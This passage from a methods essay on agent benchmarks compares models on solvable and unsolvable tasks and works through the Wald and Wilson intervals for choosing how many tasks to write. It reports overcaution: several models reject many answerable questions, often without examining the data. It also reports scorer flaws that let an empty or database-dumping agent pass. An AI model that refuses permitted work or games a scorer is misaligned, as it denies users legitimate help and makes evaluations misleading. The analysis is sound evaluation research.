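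The limit holds even if a varies from pair to pair. An agent might be more likely to attempt tasks about email than tasks about money, but as long as it treats both versions of a pair alike, its expected score on each pair is at most 25%. Its actual score could be higher by chance, but on AgentAbstain's 263 pairs it would exceed 30% less than 5% of the time.

Each version of a task needs a fresh run so that the agent can't remember the other version. If it saw both in the same run, it could attempt one and reject the other, and would be right half the time by guessing.

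If a benchmark's tasks aren't paired, the solve rate multiplied by the rejection rate can replace paired accuracy. The product equals paired accuracy if success on the two versions is independent. Like paired accuracy, it is 0% for an agent that always rejects and at most 25% for one that acts at random. On GeoBenchX, GPT-4o's solve rate of 44% and rejection rate of 59% give 26%.

Liu and colleagues also report a conditioned abstention rate, which is the share of pairs where the agent gets the unsolvable version right, counting only pairs where it gets the solvable version right. This measures restraint separately from ability, but an agent that solved one task and rejected all the others would score 100%, so the rate needs to appear next to the solve rate.

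#### An agent that does nothing

A good metric doesn't help if individual runs are scored wrongly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while a GPT-4o agent passed 35%. These 38% were deliberately impossible tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and τ-bench counted them as successes if the database was unchanged at the end. The share was 6% in the retail tasks.

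Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in WebArena, where the model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on impossible tasks. Requiring the agent to say explicitly that the task is impossible would fix both problems. In another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the scorer only checked whether the reply contained a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

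A designer can find such flaws with little effort by running a few trivial agents through the full scoring procedure before testing real ones. One should reject every task, one should return nothing, and one should attempt every task and then claim to have declined.

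## How current agents score on solvable and unsolvable tasks

In *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite data, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3 Flash solved almost the same share of the answerable questions, 73.5% and 72.6%. On the unanswerable ones, Terra declined in all 36 runs and Gemini in only 5. Other recent benchmarks show gaps nearly as large, so an agent's solve rate poorly predicts how it will handle an impossible request.

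### Results from autumn 2026

Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models up to four decades of raw satellite data for 56 sites and asked how the land had changed. Of the 238 questions, 226 have an answer, and 12 cover periods with too few clear images to support one. A model can reject any question by answering "insufficient evidence". Every model attempted every question three times, and an answerable question counted as solved only if all three answers were right. The false rejections in the table are for the 73 questions that ask what is on the ground, such as whether a forest has been cleared.

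| Model | Answerable questions solved | Correct rejections, out of 36 runs | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 35 | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 84.1% | 35 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.4% | 36 | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.0% | 30 | 5.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.0% | 36 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 73.5% | 36 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.6% | 5 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 68.1% | 33 | 1.4% |
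| Kimi K2.5 | 54.0% | 20 | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 41.2% | 32 | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 19.5% | 33 | 39.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.6% | 33 | 40.2% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol come close to doing well on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions. The three models with perfect rejection scores also rejected many answerable questions, usually after two or three tool calls and without looking at an image. Small differences in rejection scores mean little, because the 36 runs are only 12 questions repeated three times. The unanswerable questions may also be easy to spot, since an agent can count the clear images.

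*HERA* is a harder test. Each of its 60 matched pairs keeps the same request and changes the environment, so the wording doesn't reveal which version is unsolvable. *HERA* tested 20 models in a minimal tool-calling program with no special instruction about rejecting tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, rejecting 81.7% of the unsolvable versions and getting both versions right in 70.0% of pairs. Mistral Large 3 did worst, rejecting 6.7% and getting both right in 3.3%. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 rejected almost the same share of unsolvable versions (60.0% and 58.3%), but Kimi K3 got both versions right in 48.3% of pairs and Opus 5 in 38.3%.

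Agents can fail to recognize most unsolvable tasks yet almost never call a solvable one unsolvable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave agents formal planning problems, ten of them unsolvable. The agents recognized that no plan existed in 32 of 360 runs on the unsolvable problems (8.9%), and wrongly claimed that none existed in 1 of 1,440 runs on the solvable ones. By contrast, on *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), where agents must decide whether to act on incomplete evidence, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly abstained in 30.8% of cases where acting was safe, even when it could retrieve the missing evidence.

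### Are better solvers better at declining?

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on AgentAbstain's 263 matched pairs in the first half of 2026. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 13 models scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were practically tied for first place. Gemini passed 90.5% of the solvable tasks and 65.4% of the unsolvable ones, which agents should decline. Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%, and was the only model that did better on the unsolvable tasks than on the solvable ones.

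Paired accuracy depended heavily on the kind of obstacle, averaging 67% across the models when a tool was missing but 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. When the reason to decline appeared only in a tool's output, in 74% of the failures the agent had already received that output and continued with the task.

Liu and colleagues conclude that knowing when to decline is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. They give three main pieces of evidence:

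- For each model, they calculated the correlation between passing the two versions of a pair. It averaged −0.10, where 0 means no relationship, and ranged from −0.24 to +0.02.
- Newer Claude and Gemini models gained mainly on the tasks to decline, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models gained on the tasks to do and lost ground on the others.
- Models with publicly available weights did as well as closed ones on the tasks to do (81.2% against 79.6%) but worse on those to decline (53.1% against 62.4%).

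All three comparisons use AgentAbstain's "act accuracy", which only requires an agent to proceed with a task rather than decline it. They are good evidence that willingness to act and readiness to decline vary separately, but weaker evidence of how well agents solve tasks.

*HERA* does require the agent to complete the solvable version, and its results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that solving and rejecting are positively correlated. Luna solved 41 of the 60 solvable versions and rejected 37 of the 60 unsolvable ones. If the two were independent, we would expect Luna to get both versions right in about 25 pairs, but it did so in 29, a correlation of about +0.27. One model on 60 pairs is too little evidence to be sure, but the claim of independence may not hold under a stricter definition of solving.

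*Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) adapts existing shopping, command-line and question-answering benchmarks. According to Liu and colleagues, it measures whether agents stop and how quickly. According to *HERA*, which Luo, Wen and Wang also worked on, *Agentic Abstention* found that agents often fail to recognize when they should abstain.

### Reasoning, size and separate planners

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested nine models on FeasiGen's unsolvable tasks and on the original tasks from the same four collections. The models solved similar shares of the original tasks, but their false continue rates (the share of unsolvable tasks they failed to reject) differed by 50 points:

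| Model | Solve rate | False continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
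| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

These averages weight the four collections equally, although their sizes differ. Pooling all 1,036 tasks lowers GPT-5.5's false continue rate to 21.5% and Qwen3.5-9B's to 65.4%. The two OpenAI models rejected the most unsolvable tasks and solved the fewest original ones. Some of their failures on the original tasks may be false rejections, which Cheng and colleagues do not report separately.

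Reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, cut the false continue rate by 14.6 points for both Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for Qwen3.5-397B. In the transcripts where the largest model's results differed with and without reasoning, the reasoning mode tended to offer help, such as a list of outside services the user could try, when the right answer was a short refusal. Similarly, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) found that models judging the progress of computer-using agents tended to overestimate how feasible a task was when they used more reasoning effort.

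Larger models do not reliably score better either. Cheng and colleagues write that Qwen3.5 improves steadily with size, but in their results the 27B model beats both the 35B and the 122B. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 405B model continued with unsolvable tasks more often than the 70B.

The largest improvement came from splitting the work between two models. A planner first breaks the task into steps and lists the capabilities it needs, and an executor then makes the tool calls. The best pair, with Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, continued on 2.6% of the unsolvable tasks. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of executor. With GPT-5.5 as executor, the rate was 4.1% under Qwen3.5-122B, 7.3% under DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 19.6% under GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3.5-122B was the best planner tested, though it continued on 57.8% of these tasks alone.

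These results are less impressive than they look, because Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on unsolvable tasks, where a planner that stopped on every task would get a perfect score. They also publish combined scores for the pairs, but they calculate these using the executor's solve rate from when it worked alone, in effect assuming that adding a planner causes no false rejections.

### The cost of carrying on

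On FeasiGen, runs that continued used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs that stopped. At its average rates, GPT-5.5 uses about 2,400 tokens on an unsolvable task and would use about 1,300 if it always stopped. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures are about 7,000 and 1,800. The actual reduction could be larger or smaller, because the tasks on which a model stops may differ from those on which it continues.

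Krechetova and Kochedykov report token totals for all of GeoBenchX. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rejected the fewest unsolvable tasks, used 24 million input tokens. o3-mini, which rejected the most, used 3.5 million but generated about twice as many output tokens as Sonnet 3.7 (561,000 against 269,000).

A better program around a small model may be the cheapest way to reach a given level of reliability. *HERA* repeatedly revised the program that runs GPT-5.6 Luna, adding steps such as checking whether sources agree and whether the agent has permission to act. With the final version, Luna matched the 70.0% paired accuracy that GPT-6 Astra reached with the basic program, and it cost $0.0091 per task instead of Astra's $0.0610. Across 14 models, switching from the basic program to the final one roughly doubled the cost of using the same model.

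### Ability, training or instructions

In March 2025, the models on GeoBenchX seemed to face a trade-off between solving and rejecting:

| Model | Solve rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 50% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 43% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 21% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 62% |

A model can end up in the bottom rows because it can't do the tasks or because it gives up on tasks it could do. Solution length is some evidence of which happened. Krechetova and Kochedykov found that o3-mini's solutions to solvable tasks were on average 59% shorter than the reference solutions, which suggests that it rejected most of these tasks almost immediately. GPT-4o mini's were only 3% shorter, so it generally worked on the tasks before it failed or gave up.

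The cautious models on EarthRecord also seem to have rejected questions they could have solved. On the recognition questions that require making a map, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra rejected the question in 46–67% of runs, but were right in 85–98% of the runs they answered. They may have answered the easier questions, though. Of the questions that GPT-6 Astra rejected every time, Opus 5.5 solved just under half.

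Training is a plausible cause of the differences in caution. Cheng and colleagues attribute the opposite size trends in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1 to it, and it could also explain why models with similar solve rates reject such different shares of tasks. But none of these benchmarks compared models that differed only in training, so the evidence is indirect.

Instructions are easier to test, and their effects vary. An instruction to stop when a task seemed impossible made GPT-4 much more cautious on WebArena, as described earlier. On *HERA*, a similar instruction raised Luna's rejection rate from 61.7% to 68.3% and lowered its solve rate from 68.3% to 63.3%. Luna rejected only four more tasks and solved three fewer, so the change could be due to chance. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to admit ignorance on problems beyond their ability hardly changed how often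 they refused, though these models did not use tools. Tool messages can matter too. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) reports that the wording of a search tool's refusal determines whether agents abstain.

Cheng and colleagues told every model to judge whether a task was feasible before starting, which probably raised rejection rates. They did not run the models without this instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown. Without it, agents may go ahead with infeasible tasks even more often than the reported results suggest.

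An instruction to be careful mostly changes how readily an agent rejects tasks, which can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. To reduce both, the agent has to get better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The revised program in *HERA* seems to have achieved this, since it raised Luna's rejection rate to 83.3% and its solve rate to 76.7%. It also raised the rejection rate and the paired accuracy of all 19 other models. Together with the results for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on EarthRecord, this suggests that the trade-off on GeoBenchX was specific to the models tested there and their setup, and that agents can avoid much of it.

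### What rejection rate to expect

Rejection rates in earlier results vary too much for a designer to rely on a typical one when choosing the number of unsolvable tasks in advance. On the same 60 unsolvable tasks in HERA, rates ranged from 6.7% to 81.7%. A single model's rate can also change greatly with the source of the tasks. Under the same instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 70.6% of the unsolvable tasks that Cheng and colleagues made from BFCL and 0.9% of those they made from τ-bench. A pilot run with the intended agent, program and type of task would give a better estimate, but only for that combination. A benchmark meant for many agents, including future ones, needs enough tasks to give a useful estimate at any rejection rate.

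## How the Wald interval sets the number of tasks

A designer has to decide how many tasks to write before any agent has attempted them. Designers usually choose an acceptable margin of error and calculate the number of tasks from the Wald interval, which is the observed rate plus or minus a margin that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The same calculation works for a solve rate, a rejection rate or any other share of runs scored 0 or 1.

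### From one task to an interval

Suppose an agent passes a share p of some large population of tasks. On one task drawn at random, its score is 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average score is p. The variance is the average squared distance from that average. A pass lies 1 − p above it and a failure lies p below it, so:

variance of one score = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

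For an agent that passes 70% of tasks, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

The observed rate is the sum of n such scores divided by n. Variances of independent scores add up, so the sum has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error of the mean, a measure of how far the observed rate typically falls from p:

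standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400.

With enough tasks, the observed rate is approximately normally distributed. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its center, and 95% lies within 1.96. These multipliers are the values of z in the formula. For an agent with a true rate of 50% on 100 tasks, the approximation gives a 95% chance that the observed rate is within 9.8 percentage points of the true rate, or between 41 and 59 passes. The exact probability of a result in that range is 94.3%.

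The designer does not know p, so the Wald interval uses the observed rate in its place, both as the center and inside the square root:

observed rate ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), with the observed rate as p

The confidence level describes how often, over many samples, a method's intervals should contain the true rate. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, used simulation to measure how often they do. Each time, he created a population of 10,000 successes and failures with a known success rate, drew a random sample, computed the interval and checked whether it contained the known rate. The share of intervals that did is the method's coverage, which should be at least 95% for a 95% interval. The Wald interval's coverage is often lower when the sample is small or the true rate is close to 0% or 100%.

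### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula treats the tasks as independent. Suppose a designer writes 50 tasks and adds three near-copies of each, and an agent always gets all four versions right or all four wrong. With n = 200, the formula gives a margin of at most 6.9 points at 95% confidence. But the benchmark has only 50 independent outcomes, so the real margin can be as large as 13.9 points. Variants of the same seed task, such as those in GeoBenchX, probably fall between independent tasks and copies.

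The tasks must also be a random sample from the population the designer cares about. Otherwise, the agent's success rate on tasks like these could differ from its success rate on real users' requests by much more than the margin of error.

Each task should count only once in n. EarthRecord's 36 runs on unanswerable questions came from 12 questions, so using n = 36 would make the margin too narrow. If the designer averages several runs of each task, n is still the number of tasks, and the Wald interval will usually be slightly too wide because averaging removes some of the luck in individual runs.

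The formula also takes every 1 and 0 to be correct, so the margin does not cover errors by the judge or wrong labels.

### From a margin to a number of tasks

The margin of error is E = z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = z²p(1 − p)/E²

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives an example in which the expected score is 80% and the designer wants a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. The formula gives 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 245.9. The designer rounds the result up, so the evaluation needs 246 samples.

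To use the formula this way, a designer needs to guess the score in advance. If the agent in this example scored 50% instead of 80%, its margin would be 6.2 points instead of 5. The cautious choice is to set p to 0.5, because p(1 − p) is largest there, at 0.25, compared with 0.21 at p = 0.3 or 0.7 and 0.16 at p = 0.2 or 0.8. A sample large enough for a score of 50% therefore gives a smaller margin at any other score.

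Planning for a 50% rate makes sense for unsolvable tasks, because rejection rates are hard to predict. It adds relatively few tasks if the true rate is moderate. For a 5-point margin at 95% confidence, a rate of 50% requires 385 tasks, compared with 323 for a rate of 30% or 70%.

At p = 0.5, the formula gives these numbers of tasks:

| Margin of error | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
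| ±10 points | 68 | 97 |
| ±5 points | 271 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 752 | 1,068 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, because E is squared in the formula. At 95% confidence, a margin of ±10 points takes 97 tasks, ±5 points takes 385, and ±2.5 points takes 1,537. Moving from 90% to 95% confidence takes only about 42% more tasks at any margin.

The n in the formula counts only the observations that go into the rate. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) shows how this affects the size of a whole test. Its questionnaire measures how often a language model chooses each of ten values, such as security or achievement, and each question offers four of them. For a 15-point margin at 95% confidence and p = 0.5, each value must appear about 43 times. Each value appears in only four-tenths of the questions, so the questionnaire needs 107. Similarly, a 5-point margin on the rejection rate requires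 385 unsolvable tasks, however many solvable ones the benchmark has.

### GeoBenchX's 5% margin

Krechetova and Kochedykov write that their set of more than 200 tasks corresponds to a margin of about 5% at 90% confidence, "based on Wald's method". They do not state the match rate they assumed. If that rate is 0.5, the standard error for all 202 tasks is √(0.25/202), or 3.52 points, and the margin is 1.645 × 3.52 = 5.8 points. At the same rate, a 5-point margin would require 271 tasks.

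The margin falls to 5.0 points when the match rate is near 25% or 75%. At either rate the formula gives 203 tasks, so Krechetova and Kochedykov may have planned for one of them. They may also have just rounded generously. At 95% confidence, the level that most of the other benchmarks here use, the margin is up to 6.9 points.

The seven models later had match rates of about 32% to 51%, pooled over solvable and unsolvable tasks. These rates give margins of error of 5.4 to 5.8 percentage points at 90% confidence.

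There is a more favorable way to calculate these margins. The plain formula treats the mix of solvable and unsolvable tasks as partly a matter of luck, as if a new sample of 202 tasks might contain 115 solvable ones. If the 104 solvable and 98 unsolvable tasks are instead a fixed part of the design, that source of chance disappears. The variance of the pooled rate is then:

(104/202)² × s(1 − s)/104 + (98/202)² × r(1 − r)/98

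where s is the solve rate and r is the rejection rate. For o3-mini, with rates of 21% and 76%, this reduces the margin from 5.8 to 4.8 points. For Gemini 2.0, whose two rates are almost equal, the margin stays at about 5.8. "About 5%" is therefore a fair description for some of the models, but only for their pooled match rates on tasks with GeoBenchX's mix. The separate solve and rejection rates have wider margins.

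### Sampling from a fixed list

A designer needs a smaller sample to estimate something about a fixed list of tasks. Cheng and colleagues used the same formula, which they attribute to the statistician William Cochran, to decide how many of FeasiGen's 1,036 "unsolvable" labels to check by hand. With 95% confidence, a 5-point margin and p = 0.5, it gives 385 tasks. They then applied a finite population correction, which reduces the sample because each label checked leaves fewer unknown labels on the list.

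When someone samples n items from a list of N without picking any item twice, the variance of the observed rate is:

p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The second factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the list. It is 0 when the sample is the whole list, since no labels are left unchecked. Setting the margin and solving for n again gives:

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N)

where n₀ is the number of tasks from the ordinary formula. For FeasiGen, this is 385 / (1 + 384/1,036) = 280.9, which rounds up to 281.

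Cheng and colleagues report a sample of 283 rather than 281, apparently because of rounding within the four source collections. They divided the sample in proportion to the collections' sizes, which for 281 tasks gives 120.7, 81.4, 49.9 and 29.0. The last figure is slightly above 29, so rounding each one up gives 121, 82, 50 and 30. These are the numbers they used, and they add up to 283.

The correction makes a big difference for short lists but almost none for long ones:

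| Tasks on the list | Tasks to check for ±5 points at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 202 | 133 |
| 1,036 | 281 |
| 10,000 | 371 |
| 1,000,000 | 385 |

The annotators confirmed 94.7% of the labels, far from the 50% assumed in the calculation. At 94.7%, the Wald margin is 2.6 points without the finite population correction and 2.2 with it. Cheng and colleagues published an interval of 91.4% to 96.8%, calculated by Wilson's method, which is more reliable near 100%. The interval's width matches the formula without the correction, so they seem to have used the correction to choose the sample size but not to calculate the interval. This makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary for a statement about these 1,036 tasks.

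#### When the correction applies

The correction is right for questions about the list itself, such as what share of its labels are wrong, and for predicting an expensive agent's score on the rest of a benchmark after running it on a random part. Suppose a team runs 100 of GeoBenchX's 202 tasks and the agent passes half of them. The margin of error for its score on the full benchmark is then 7.0 points at 95% confidence.

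The margin from those 100 runs is 9.8 points for the agent's success rate on similar tasks that nobody has written yet. The correction doesn't apply here because the population of such tasks is practically unlimited. If the team applied it anyway, the margin would fall to zero after all 202 tasks were run, which would wrongly imply that the team knew exactly how the agent performs on every possible mapping request.

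NIST draws the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. According to its summary, the simple average with its usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, these intervals are too wide because they include variation from sampling questions, even though the questions are fixed. Benchmark accuracy still has some uncertainty because results vary between runs.

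*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind the summary, also describes models that estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. In NIST's example, these models narrow the intervals for generalized accuracy, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### How recent benchmarks use the interval

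*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wald interval to report uncertainty after testing. Its 307 tasks are household problems, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The agent proposes a plan and learns of a hidden constraint, such as having no iron at home, only when the plan violates it. The tasks are a filtered selection from an older dataset, so their number probably did not come from a sample-size calculation.

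With 307 tasks, the margin at 95% confidence is at most 5.6 points. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 67.75%, and its Wald interval is 62.5% to 73.0%. That accuracy is an average of three runs, so the interval is probably a little too wide. Qwen3-8B, which scored 14.4%, has a smaller margin of 3.9 points because its accuracy is further from 50%.

The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about where to set the passing threshold. To pass, a plan must satisfy every constraint and average at least 4 out of 5 from three model judges on each aspect of quality, such as safety and effectiveness. When Liu, Qian and colleagues raised this threshold to 4.33, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 53.75%, and when they lowered it to 3.66, accuracy rose to 77.52%. Both changes are larger than the 5.2-point margin. More tasks would narrow the interval around each of these scores but wouldn't help determine which threshold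 is right.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the margin by using software to generate more tasks in managing computer networks. For a planning task, the software picks a random starting network and a random series of changes, applies the changes to find the correct final state, and describes the request with a template. For a repair task, it breaks a working network, which the agent must fix. An emulator then runs the agent's commands and checks the outcome, so nobody has to write a reference solution for each task.

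Zhou and colleagues compared five agents on small and large sets of these problems. For data center planning, they increased the number of queries 50-fold, from 100 to 5,000, which cuts the largest possible margin of error at 95% confidence to about one-seventh, from 9.8 to 1.4 points. For repairing the network rules of an online shop, they went from 150 queries to 2,000, which cuts it from 8.0 to 2.2 points. They report that the overlap between agents' intervals dropped from as much as 85% to zero. On the small planning set, the GPT-4o agent's interval overlapped by more than half with those of two Qwen agents. On the large set, the GPT-4o agent was clearly ahead.

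Randomly generated tasks satisfy the independence assumption better than hand-picked ones do. But the planning queries combine only 12 types of action, so the 1.4-point margin applies only to the kinds of requests this generator produces. A mapping benchmark could also generate tasks by inserting different countries and distances into the Bangladesh railway question. Five thousand versions would measure very precisely how well an agent answers that type of question, but would provide little information about how well it handles heatmaps or rainfall data.

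### Precision and the cost of tasks

When experts write tasks by hand, the number they can produce often determines the margin of error. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 1,000 tasks took experts an average of 4.6 hours each to write, verify and document. Each task is a request in ordinary language that an agent has to fulfill with real online services, usually by combining two or more. The experts also had to choose the tools, add plausible distractors, record a working solution and list the facts that a correct answer must contain.

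At that rate, the whole benchmark took about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The cost of other margins at 95% confidence and p = 0.5 would be:

| Margin of error | Tasks | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 450 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 1,770 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 4,910 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 44,200 |

The first few hundred tasks reduce the margin of error the most. Adding 100 tasks takes 460 hours, which cuts the margin from 9.8 to 6.9 points for a benchmark that has 100 tasks but by less than 0.2 points for one that has 900. GeoBenchX's tasks probably took less time to write, because they are single sentences that use a shared set of tools. Even at 4.6 hours each, the 69 more tasks it needs for a 5-point margin at 90% confidence would take about 320 hours.

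Bandi and colleagues argue that the work of writing tasks and custom checks by hand has kept several similar benchmarks below 250 tasks, too few for robust comparisons. Their examples include MCP-Universe with 231 tasks, MCPMark with 127 and Toolathlon with 108. At 95% confidence, the largest Wald margins of error for these benchmarks are 6.4, 8.7 and 9.4 percentage points, respectively.

Their own intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the results. They drew 1,000 tasks with replacement from their 1,000, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the pass rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the rates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this gave 78.2% plus or minus 2.5 points. The Wald formula gives 2.6, so the simpler calculation is just as good with this many tasks and a rate well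 away from 100%.

Adding tasks stops being worthwhile when other errors are larger than the margin. Bandi and colleagues had three language models judge every answer, and each agent's pass rate varied by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the judge. Another 3,000 tasks would cut the margin from about 2.5 points to 1.25 and take 13,800 hours, but the judges would probably still disagree by a similar amount. Using some of that time to check the judges would improve the scores more.

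Every agent also has to run each additional task. On MCP-Atlas, the average time per task ranged from 27 seconds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 194 seconds for o3 Pro. At that rate, o3 Pro would need about 54 hours to run all 1,000 tasks one after another.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), a paper on testing whether a compressed model performs as well as the original, recommends declaring the margin before running anything. An evaluator who has too few items for that margin should add more or choose a wider margin and report it. A designer with the budget for 200 tasks would therefore declare a margin of 7 points at 95% confidence, or pay for another 185 tasks to reduce it to 5.

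## When the Wald interval is wrong and what to use instead

The easiest group of tasks in GeoBenchX has only six unsolvable ones. If an agent rejects none of them, its observed rejection rate p is 0%, so p(1 − p) is 0 and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. That is too narrow, because an agent that rejects 30% of such tasks in the long run would still reject none of the six about 12% of the time. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 0% to 39% at 95% confidence.

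The Wald interval can also include impossible rates. In Cheng and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a false continue rate of 99.1% on the 107 unsolvable tasks from τ-bench, or 106 tasks. The 95% Wald interval for that rate is 97.2% to 100.9%. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values but leave the lower end too high, since the Wilson interval is 94.9% to 99.8%. With at least 14 tasks, the 95% Wald interval goes above 100% whenever all but one, two or three of the runs have the outcome being counted.

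### Coverage below the stated level

An interval can look sensible and still contain the true rate less often than its label promises. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval for many true rates and sample sizes. It is often below 95%, and it jumps erratically:

| True rate | Tasks | Actual coverage |
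|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 18 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 20% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 10.6% | 100 | 95.2% |
| 10.7% | 100 | 91.1% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

Coverage jumps because an agent can only pass a whole number of tasks. With 6 passes in 100, for example, the Wald interval ends at about 10.65%, so it contains a true rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%. An agent with a true rate near 10.7% gets exactly 6 passes about 4% of the time, so coverage drops by about 4 percentage points as the true rate rises past 10.65%. Every standard method has jumps like this, but the Wald interval has larger ones and lower average coverage.

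Many textbooks allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five (or ten). Brown and colleagues reject these rules. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on 40 tasks has 20 expected successes and 20 expected failures, but the Wald interval's coverage is only 91.9%. In large samples with at least five expected successes, its coverage can still be as low as 87%, while the Wilson interval's stays above 93%.

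For rates near the middle, the shortfall is usually small. With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50%, the Wald interval's coverage is 94.3%. Unchecked labels are a bigger problem than that. The 79.2% coverage in the table's last row is more serious, and it shows that the Wald interval can be unreliable even with hundreds of tasks when failures or successes are very rare.

### The Wilson interval

The Wald interval goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate. Wilson's method, from 1927, instead tests every possible true rate and includes in the interval those that would not make the observed score surprising.

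For a candidate rate θ, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). The 95% interval contains every θ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of θ. For the agent that rejected none of six tasks, a true rate of 30% would give a standard error of 18.7 points. The observed 0% would then be 1.6 standard errors away, so 30% is in the interval. A true rate of 50% would give a standard error of 20.4 points and put the observed rate 2.4 standard errors away, so 50% is outside the interval. The upper limit is 39%.

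At the two ends of the interval, the distance is exactly z standard errors:

(p − θ)² = z²θ(1 − θ)/n

where p is the observed rate. This is a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the limits of the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In Cheng and colleagues' check of FeasiGen's labels, the annotators confirmed 268 of 283, so p is 0.9470. With z = 1.96:

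- p + z²/(2n) = 0.9470 + 0.0068 = 0.9538
- z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) = 1.96 × √(0.0001774 + 0.0000120) = 0.0270
- 1 + z²/n = 1.0136

The lower limit is (0.9538 − 0.0270)/1.0136 = 91.4% and the upper limit is (0.9538 + 0.0270)/1.0136 = 96.8%. The Wald interval is 92.1% to 97.3%.

The Wilson interval is not centered on the observed rate. It extends 3.3 points below 94.7% but only 2.1 points above, because there is less room between the rate and 100%. Its center is the success rate after adding about four imaginary tasks to the sample and counting half of them as successes. This barely moves the center with 283 real tasks, but with six tasks and no successes it moves the center from 0% to about 20%.

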